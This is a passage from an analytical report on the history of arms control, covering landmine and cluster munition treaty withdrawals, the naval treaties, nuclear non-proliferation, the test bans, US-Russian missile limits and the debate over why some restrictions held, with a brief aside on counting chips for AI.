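Ukraine's case is more serious for the treaty, because Ukraine remains a member and is at war. Under the treaty, a state cannot leave during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text has no provision for suspension. Russian forces had laid mines on a vast scale, and their minefields had done much to stall Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. ABC News reports that the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines too.

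The remaining members have responded only with statements. At a meeting in December 2025, members of the mine treaty expressed "regret" at the five withdrawals and affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text on the withdrawals was too weak. Norway, Belgium and Austria were among the states that sent the United Nations formal objections to Ukraine's suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At least 47 countries had earlier condemned Lithuania's departure from the cluster munition treaty. Neither treaty gives its members a way to punish a state that leaves, and several of the critics are NATO allies of the five and have strong reasons not to try.

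Only neighbours of Russia have left the mine and cluster munition treaties. The mine treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined. Lithuania is the only state to have left the cluster munition ban, though Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined it.

### Does breadth weaken a ban?

The history of gas suggests that broadening the ban did not make states less willing to keep it, contrary to what the common view predicts. The narrowest rule, of 1899, lasted less than a year of war, and the broader ones that followed did better. Breadth should not get all the credit, since armies had meanwhile learned what gas could and could not do, and the 1993 convention brought inspectors as well as wider wording.

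The gas and germ bans covered a broad range of agents but left governments free to do nearly everything they wanted with them for other purposes. Chemists can still make chlorine, doctors can still grow dangerous bacteria, and police can still use tear gas. A government therefore gives up much less under a ban that covers every poisonous chemical than under a ban on a narrower category that its army relies on. The broad definition also rules out substitutes. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention leaves armies no lawful gas to switch to, whereas after the 1899 ban on expanding bullets they could lawfully switch to bullets that tumbled.

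Broad bans have two drawbacks. When a ban depends on purpose, outsiders find it hard to tell a breach from legitimate work, as with the supposed medicine factories in the Soviet Union. A broad ban can also deter major military powers from joining. The United States, Russia and China accepted the weak rule on how mines may be used but not the complete ban, which has had excellent compliance from states that mostly did not expect to need mines.

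### Does a ban survive once its members feel threatened?

Eight members of the mine treaty shared a border with Russia when the war in Ukraine began. Five have left, and Ukraine has stopped observing the ban. The other two are Belarus, which is Russia's ally, and Norway, which has only a short border with Russia in the Arctic. No other member has withdrawn. When a weapon is useful in defence, having a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty seems almost enough to make a state stop complying.

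Norway and Lebanon are partial exceptions. Norway has stayed in the Mine Ban Convention and objected to Ukraine's suspension. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praises Lebanon for joining during a conflict on its own territory. But the Lebanese army was not planning to stop an Israeli advance with minefields, and Lebanon already has many old mines to clear, so membership brought help with clearance while giving up little of military value.

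Fear of Russia alone does not explain the withdrawals, because the same countries have kept the ban on chemical weapons. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states all remain in the 1993 convention, as does Ukraine, even while it accuses Russia of gassing its soldiers. Gas would do little to stop a Russian advance, and Russia could respond with more gas. Russia also belongs to the convention, so a neighbour that left would give up its legal grounds for complaint. By contrast, Russia already lays mines wherever it fights, so its neighbours had no Russian restraint to lose by leaving the mine ban. A Finnish minefield would lie on Finnish soil and would mostly endanger Russian soldiers and, later, Finns.

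## Have states ever kept a limit on a general military capability?

States have kept limits on a general military capability several times, usually for between ten and thirty years. Five naval powers capped their battle fleets from 1922 to 1936. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, capped their long-range nuclear forces for most of the period from 1972 to 2026, and all but nine countries now do without nuclear weapons. Each of these limits worked by counting something the capability depended on that was slow and expensive to make. Governments refused the broadest proposals, such as Russia's proposed freeze on armaments in 1899 and the abolition of bombers in the 1930s.

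| Limit | What governments counted | States it needed | How others could see cheating | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament of Germany, 1919 | Soldiers, guns, warships | Germany, and victors willing to enforce it | Allied inspectors until 1927 | About 15 years, with much evasion | Hitler renounced it in 1935 and nobody stopped him |
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Tonnage of large warships, later of smaller ones too | Five | Diplomats, spies and the press watched shipyards | 14 years | Japan rejected its share |
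| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Uranium and the plants that process it | Two above all | International ownership and inspection | Never began | Neither side would move first |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Nuclear explosions above ground, under water and in space | Three at first | Fallout and other signals | Still in force | |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Nearly all | International inspectors | Still in force | North Korea has left |
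| SALT agreements, 1972 and 1979 | Missile launchers, later bombers too | Two | Satellites | About 14 years | The United States dropped the limits in 1986 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defence sites, interceptors, radars | Two | Satellites | 30 years | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | Two | Inspectors and satellites | 31 years | The United States accused Russia of cheating and left |
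| START I and New START, 1991 and 2010 | Launchers and warheads | Two above all | Inspectors, data exchanges, satellites | 1994 to 2026, with a short gap | New START expired without a successor |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 44 named states | Earthquake sensors and other detectors | Never legally in force, but widely observed | |

### The disarmament of Germany

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) capped the German army at 100,000 men and the navy at six old battleships and some smaller vessels. It forbade tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, so that Germany could not build up a large reserve by training men for a year and sending them home. Allied inspectors destroyed tens of thousands of guns before they left in 1927.

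Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles from the start. The treaty required long terms of service to limit reserves, and the army used those years to train its soldiers to lead a much larger force later. German pilots and tank crews practised at secret schools in the Soviet Union, and German engineers designed submarines for foreign navies from an office in the Netherlands. The treaty restricted heavy artillery but did not mention rockets, and around 1930 the army began the research that eventually produced the V-2 missile.

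The limits still kept Germany weak for about fifteen years. When Hitler took power in 1933, the army was roughly the permitted size, and Germany had neither a combat-ready air force nor a tank force. Allied inspectors had reported much of the cheating, but when Hitler announced an air force and conscription in March 1935, no government used force against him. Three months later, Britain agreed to let Germany build a navy 35 per cent as large as Britain's.

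Versailles is a poor model for a voluntary agreement, because Germany signed under threat of invasion and German politicians of nearly every party wanted to escape the terms. But it does show that detecting a breach achieves little if nobody is willing to respond.

### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better test because its five signatories joined freely, to avoid a ruinous arms race. Scharre and Lamberth give the fleet ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France. This allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000. The treaty also set a separate total for aircraft carriers, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and paused most battleship construction for ten years.

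Under these terms, the signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships, including some under construction, even though admirals regarded battleships as the main measure of sea power. Japan accepted a smaller share partly because Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew the smallest share Japan would accept.

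The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and guns of no more than eight inches, but it did not limit how many a navy could have. All five powers were soon building cruisers at or near those limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruiser numbers, but France and Italy declined to take part. Britain and the United States then quarrelled because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones.

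In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan finally capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan then built "light" cruisers with six-inch guns, and replaced the guns with eight-inch ones after the treaties lapsed. Foreign observers could count ships much more easily than weigh them. Britain discovered that the Italian cruiser Gorizia was well over the weight limit only when the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

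The 1930 treaty also required submarines to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. Scharre and Lamberth explain that submarines could hardly obey this rule, because they were fragile on the surface and had no room for prisoners. In September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rule, then relaxed the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In this case, capping the number of submarines in peacetime was easier than restricting what they did in war.

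Many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Admiral Katō Kanji's "Fleet Faction" wanted parity with the United States, while the rival "Treaty Faction" thought Japan would lose an unrestricted building race. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the London terms. Japan gave notice in December 1934, walked out of the next conference, and let the limits lapse at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, nearly twice the old maximum size.

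Scharre and Lamberth call the treaties unsuccessful in the long term but credit them with 14 years of restraint. The treaties ended because a rising power no longer accepted the share it had agreed to, and hidden cheating played little part.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 American officials proposed a far more ambitious limit. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal, was based on the fact that every atomic bomb needs uranium or plutonium. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts, the plan was for a new United Nations authority to own and run all mining, refining and production of bomb material. The authority would also supply fuel to national power plants, license and inspect them, and do its own research on peaceful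 and military uses of atomic energy.

The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police national factories that had a legal right to make bomb material. Its proposal to let only the authority own such factories would in effect have created a focal point, because the discovery of a single national one would prove a breach.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added that violators should face certain punishment and that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing weapons first. The American plan would have made the Soviet Union open its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, and Gromyko's would have made the United States disarm before it could check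 anyone else. Stalin also had a bomb program under way. In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The AI Safety Fundamentals collection concludes that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that normal politics has failed, but that this support can be weak and short-lived. The plan also shows that having a scarce material to control is not enough, because the two governments also needed to trust each other during the transition and did not.

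### Counting bomb material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed in 1968, kept the focus on bomb material but dropped international ownership. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to build or acquire them. In return, these members may use nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

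Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the promise by accounting for nuclear material. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly enough for one bomb. In 1992, their samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

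Counting works less well at sites a government has not declared. Iraq ran a large secret bomb programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, the agency drew up an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but members can choose whether to accept it.

Some legal activities also bring a state close to a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Power plants commonly use fuel enriched to around 4 per cent, and bombs use about 90 per cent. Enrichment gets easier as it proceeds, because the early stages remove most of the unwanted material. If an enrichment plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, reaching 4 per cent takes about two-thirds of the work needed for 90 per cent. Reaching 60 per cent, as Iran has done, takes about 98 per cent of it. A member that complies with the treaty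 can therefore hold most of the capability that the treaty is meant to limit.

The record is nevertheless impressive. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Rosenthal and Stern, in a chapter excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, count nine nuclear states today, only three of which acquired weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq, Libya and Syria also secretly pursued weapons while they were members, and all three failed.

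Rosenthal and Stern doubt that one cause explains all this restraint. American alliances gave Japan and much of Europe less reason to want a bomb, and sanctions made trying to build one costly. Force mattered too, as when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Many members would probably never have built nuclear weapons anyway, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty worked, as with blinding lasers. But the accounting gave tempted governments reason to believe that their rivals were not building bombs, and a warning if they were.

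The treaty is under more strain than it has been for decades. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the latest review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under inspection. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, described continuing divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful nuclear energy.

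Iran may leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on 13 November that Iranian politicians were openly discussing withdrawal. Ten days later Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). A state whose inspected sites have been attacked has less reason to think that membership protects it. Iran's departure could also prompt Saudi Arabia to reconsider its own restraint.

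### The test bans

Limits on nuclear testing make new warheads harder to develop but do not cap how many a state owns. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout drifts across borders, so each government could detect an atmospheric test from outside the country that carried it out. They did not include underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, notes that all the nuclear states went on testing underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

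A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles, describes how the treaty stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Checking the size of a test was much harder than detecting that one had taken place, because the same explosion shakes the ground more strongly in some kinds of rock than in others. American experts therefore disagreed about how large the Soviet tests were. In 1988 scientists from each side measured a test at the other's site, and both governments ratified the treaty in 1990.

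The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force, including those of the United States, Russia and China. Its network of sensors operates even though the treaty is not in force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times, most recently in 2017. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that no state is openly violating the ban, after an earlier era in which states set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions.

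The remaining dispute concerns very small tests. In 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting one at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association calls the sensor data inconclusive. Short-notice inspections might settle the matter, but they cannot begin until the treaty takes legal effect. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that Russia and China deny President Trump's accusations against them.

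A state can muffle a nuclear test by carrying it out in a large underground cavity. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to spot such tests. The voluntary halt was also easier for some states than for others. The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests and can check its warheads with computer models built on that data, whereas China stopped after fewer than fifty.

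### Launchers and warheads

In 1972, in the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, meaning underground silos and launch tubes on submarines. They chose launchers because satellites could photograph them, but could not count missiles in a warehouse or see how many warheads a missile carried. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

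This choice encouraged them to put more warheads on each missile. Since 1970 the United States had been deploying missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), warheads that could separate and strike different targets. In the late 1960s its 1,000 Minuteman silos held one warhead each. By 1975, 550 of those silos held three each, which brought the total to 2,100 warheads. The Soviet Union followed with heavy missiles that could carry up to ten. Both sides' stocks of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

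MIRVs also made a crisis more dangerous. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use up two missiles to destroy one, and ends up worse off. With ten warheads per missile, one missile can destroy five, so each side has a reason to fire first. Engineers had designed MIRVs before SALT, partly to overwhelm missile defences, so SALT did not create this problem. But the United States was ahead in the technology and did not want to trade it away, and a limit on silos left MIRVs as the easiest way to expand an arsenal.

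Later agreements had more careful rules for counting weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979, capped missiles with multiple warheads. If any missile of a type had been flown with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying them. The United States never ratified it, but both sides roughly followed its limits until 1986. START I, signed in 1991, capped warheads at 6,000 per side and added on-site inspections. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the cap to 1,550 and let inspectors pick a missile at short notice and check how many warheads it carried. It still counted each bomber as one warhead, even if the bomber could carry many more.

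Two other treaties limited the kinds of missile the superpowers could have. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side only two sites for shooting down long-range missiles, later cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. The reasoning was that defences on one side would push the other to build more missiles. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar that the Soviet Union was building illegally near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against states such as North Korea. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. A total ban made inspection simpler, because finding even one missile would prove a violation.

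Scharre and Lamberth think the superpowers' rules could be complicated because only two states had to agree and because the rules applied in peacetime. That seems right, but some of the limits also required little sacrifice. The United States had stopped adding silos years before SALT froze their number, and the deepest cuts came after the Cold War, when neither side needed so many warheads. The missile defence treaty is stronger evidence of restraint, because both governments had been developing defences and the Soviet Union had already built some around Moscow.

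### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on American and Russian nuclear forces. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits but Washington wanted a better deal that included China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) also says that President Trump turned the offer down.

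Talks on a replacement have not begun. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for new limits, points out that these three states, with Britain and France, have had such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. It wants all five to freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. The United States could add warheads quickly, because many of its missiles carry fewer than they could.

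Including China makes the bargain harder. The United States and Russia could accept equal totals because their forces were similar in size. China has far fewer warheads and is building more, so a cap at current levels would lock in its inferiority, much as the 5:5:3 naval ratio did for Japan. Equal caps for all three would let China expand, and American planners worry that they would then face two rivals with combined forces twice the size of their own.

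### Is something to count enough?

A general capability is easier to limit when it depends on something scarce and countable, but this helps less if states can find a substitute. A state cannot build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium. But navies could fight without battleships, so they shifted money to cruisers when treaties limited battleships, and a state can add to its nuclear firepower without adding silos. Soldiers are easy to count, but a state can train more of them quickly and hide others as policemen or reservists. For AI today, chips are the obvious candidate for something to count.

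The parties also have to accept the numbers. A number can be divided into shares, which makes a bargain possible, but it also leaves the side with the smaller share with a lasting grievance. Germany, Japan and Iran all complained that the rules treated them as inferior. The Baruch Plan failed even though bombs could be counted, because the Soviet Union had none and the United States would not give up its own first.

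The number of states that must give up something they want probably matters more to whether a limit holds than the number that sign. The NPT has about 190 members, which seems to contradict the idea that limits need few parties. But only a few members were seriously trying to build a bomb, and a small group of governments controlled most of the relevant technology and could refuse to export it.

These successful limits were less general than they first appear. The Russian proposal of 1899 would have capped whole military budgets, while the Washington treaty capped only certain ships. Governments restrained a broad capability by regulating a fairly specific object, then had to extend the rules as rivals found ways around them. The common view that states rarely accept a cap on military power as such is right, but it does not account for these indirect limits.

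Most of these limits ended publicly. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaties, the United States gave six months' notice before leaving the missile defence treaty, and New START expired on schedule. Secret cheating did more damage to the intermediate-range missile treaty, but the United States publicly accused Russia of violations for years before withdrawing. Rivals therefore usually had some time to respond, unlike an army surprised by gas in 1915.

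## What separates the restrictions that held from those that failed?

States have mostly kept restrictions when they gave up little by obeying and feared how a rival would respond to a breach. Restrictions also held better when the rules were clear and breaches were easy to see. It mattered less whether a rule covered one weapon or a broad capability, partly because governments choose the kind of rule based on how much they want the weapon. The evidence comes from a few dozen cases, and scholars who classify them differently reach somewhat different conclusions.

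### A count of 37 restrictions

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control and judge how well each one worked. Seven date from before 1868, such as the medieval church's ban on the crossbow. The table below sorts the other 37 by kind of restriction. It separates rules on use into those about targets and methods and those about places, because the two groups fared very differently. "Successful" includes restrictions that Scharre and Lamberth call successful with some exceptions.

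| Kind | Number | Successful | Partial or temporary | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a weapon | 16 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule on use: targets or methods | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rule on use: places | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on a capability | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Control of an input | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| General rule against cruel weapons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bans on a weapon did far better than rules on targets and methods. The rules on undefended cities, submarines and land mines all failed, and the rule on incendiary weapons had mixed success. If the twelve successes had been spread at random across the twenty bans and rules, the chance that none would fall among the four rules on targets and methods is only about one in seventy. There is also some support for the common view that bans hold better than limits on a capability, since three-quarters of the bans succeeded but only half of the limits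 did. However, none of the limits counts as an outright failure. Four of them, including the limits on battle fleets and missile defences, worked for a time and then collapsed.

These scores depend heavily on judgement. Scharre and Lamberth reached the verdicts while arguing that complete bans work better than partial ones, and the cases can be sorted in more than one way. For example, they label the 1907 rule on undefended cities a ban on use, but it appears above as a rule on use because it let armies bomb defended cities. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could count as a ban on a weapon, and the superpowers' unwritten restraint on anti-satellite weapons could count as a limit on a capability.

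The cases also overlap. Poison, gas and germs account for five of the sixteen bans and four of the twelve that succeeded, and a single old aversion to poison may explain several of those successes. The table dates from 2022, and since then New START has expired and five states have left the mine ban. Downgrading both would leave eleven successes among the sixteen bans and three among the eight limits on a capability.

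The count also leaves out most proposals that governments rejected. The Russian arms freeze of 1899, the abolition of bombers and the Baruch Plan would add three failures to the limits on a capability. The 1899 proposals on muskets, mining shells and rams would add three to the bans. Limits on a capability would then have succeeded in four of eleven cases, and bans in twelve of nineteen. So most of the support for the common view comes from restrictions that states refuse to accept.

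All five rules about places succeeded. They keep weapons out of Antarctica, nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of certain regions, weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and all weapons off the moon. Scharre and Lamberth explain that such rules have worked only where the line was clear and the weapons would have been of little use. For example, a state that keeps missiles off the seabed can still launch them from silos and submarines.

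### The rule that submarines could not obey

Submarines account for two of the five outright failures. Russia proposed banning them at the 1899 Hague conference, when many delegates thought they could only defend coasts and would mainly help countries that could not afford a large navy. The conference voted the ban down, so the older law of naval warfare applied. Under that law, a warship could attack enemy warships without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship, its captain had to stop the ship, search it for war supplies and get the crew to safety.

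A cruiser could do all this, but a submarine was too cramped and too fragile on the surface. German submarines still followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, which amounted to a blockade of Germany. Germany replied in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning.

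The United States then proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed. Britain refused, arguing among other things that submarines could not really follow such a rule, though its own policies had helped to make that true. Britain had started arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, told Parliament that the guns were only for defence against other armed merchant ships. But the government secretly told captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously chasing them, even if it had not attacked, and later told them to ram surfaced submarines. Throughout, it claimed civilian protection for their crews.

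On 7 May 1915 a German submarine torpedoed the liner Lusitania and killed more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After another sinking and another American protest that August, Germany ordered its captains to warn passenger ships and let everyone on board reach safety. Attacks on merchant ships declined for the rest of 1915, and Germany alternated between attack and restraint through 1916. In January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, it dropped all limits, and the United States declared war in April.

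Fear of American entry into the war restrained Germany more than the law or the threat of British submarines did. Britain could not retaliate in kind with much effect because its blockade had already cut off most of Germany's sea trade. The restraint ended once German leaders decided that they could win before American troops arrived.

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain, which depended on imported food, proposed abolishing submarines. France and others replied that the problem was how navies used them. Governments therefore restated, in 1930 and 1936, the old rule that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. The rule collapsed again soon after war began in 1939, partly because British merchant ships now carried radios as well as guns, so any ship that spotted a submarine could call in warships.

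Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. Navies could at least have followed it, but states seem unlikely to have accepted it. France would not give up submarines even in peacetime, and they were Germany's best means of attacking British trade.

### Which forces obeyed, and which weapons they gave up

In the 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared the rules on submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War. Legro judged the submarine rules the most robust because they were precise, long-established and widely accepted, yet they collapsed first, while the less robust rule against gas held. Legro attributed the difference to military culture, meaning each service's settled idea of how it ought to fight. German submariners had prepared for a war on trade and the RAF for a bombing war, but most armies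 saw gas as alien to their profession. This is close to an argument from military value, except that officers judge value partly by habit.

Gas was easier to withhold than bombers because leaders controlled its use. That control may also explain why Morrow found better compliance on gas than on the treatment of civilians. Rules protecting civilians depend on thousands of people obeying them in the middle of a fight, and any frightened or angry soldier can break them.

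Watts starts from the weapon and considers six criteria: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military hospitals can treat the wounds it causes, whether it upsets the existing order, and how notorious it has become. Effectiveness matters most. For Watts, it includes both the ability to reach new targets and the promise of victory, which nuclear weapons offered in 1945.

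A weapon's novelty is a less clear guide to whether a restriction will hold. Governments agreed early on to restrict gas and aerial bombing, but not submarines or nuclear weapons. Watts draws on the writer Robert O'Connell, who argues that officers readily accept weapons with familiar predecessors, as the missile has in the catapult, and distrust those without any.

Crootof's eight factors for successful bans overlap with these. Bans do better if a weapon causes needless suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, if it is not very effective, and if armies have other ways to do the same job. A clear and narrow rule, earlier law on the subject, a public campaign, and enough committed states also help. Crootof finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and that nothing else could replace at the time.

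The last factor, commitment by states, is nearly the same as the outcome it is meant to explain. Crootof calls it the best indicator of success, but a government that is committed to a ban has already decided to keep it. Narrowness is also hard to define. Crootof's examples include the germ weapons treaty, which exempts peaceful research, and the mine ban, which exempts anti-vehicle mines. But the germ weapons treaty covers every germ and toxin, so in that sense it is very broad. Both treaties allow the activities governments most wanted to keep, so "narrow" in these examples mostly means that governments give up little by obeying.

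### Inspection and its price

A rule may also fail because nobody can check it. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how members check on each other. From most to least oversight, some have independent inspectors, some rely only on states' reports about themselves, and some only let states raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight at all. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

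That count measures oversight, not compliance, so it does not show that unsupervised rules fail. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using gas have no inspectors, and both have held fairly well. New START had thorough inspections and is no longer in force. Wan and colleagues conclude that states accept inspectors only at the rare moments when they are highly vulnerable to each other and trust each other. But an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American online journal, finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) says that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can also create an opening.

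States might refuse inspectors because they plan to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show why an honest state might refuse them too. In their model one state could secretly arm and another tries to catch it. Both gain from a deal, because it saves them an arms race or a war. The honest course has to pay better than cheating, and leaving aside a small discount for the future, that requires:

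(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states together, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose the deal saves 10, an attempt costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, and success is worth 30. To deter cheating, the other state needs an 11 per cent chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If success is worth 90, it needs a 78 per cent chance.

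If spies and satellites cannot gather enough information to detect cheating, a deal requires the suspected state to let inspectors in. But if inspectors also learn things that make the other side prefer an attack or an arms build-up to the deal, the inspected state is safer refusing. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They show that without it, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the inspected state could give inspectors full access.

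Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

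The trade-off also helps to explain why naval limits fared better than limits on armies and air forces between the world wars. Navies could watch each other's shipyards from outside, but the other limits would have needed inspectors. British ministers feared that inspections would expose what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. American officials feared that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were. Britain had other reasons to resist limits on bombers, including its wish to keep bombing rebels in its colonies, so the trade-off was probably only part of the explanation.

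States can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same in return. The 1987 treaty instead let inspectors watch one production plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

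Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the difficulty of verifying a deal without exposing secrets depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military and civilian versions apart and how widely the armed forces and the economy depend on it. The harder the versions are to tell apart, the more inspection a deal needs. The more widely a state uses the technology, the more secrets an inspector will see.

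| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since about 1970 | States accept close inspection, as with nuclear material |
| Many uses | States watch from outside or restrict inspectors, as with warships | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons, armed drones and satellites since the 1970s |

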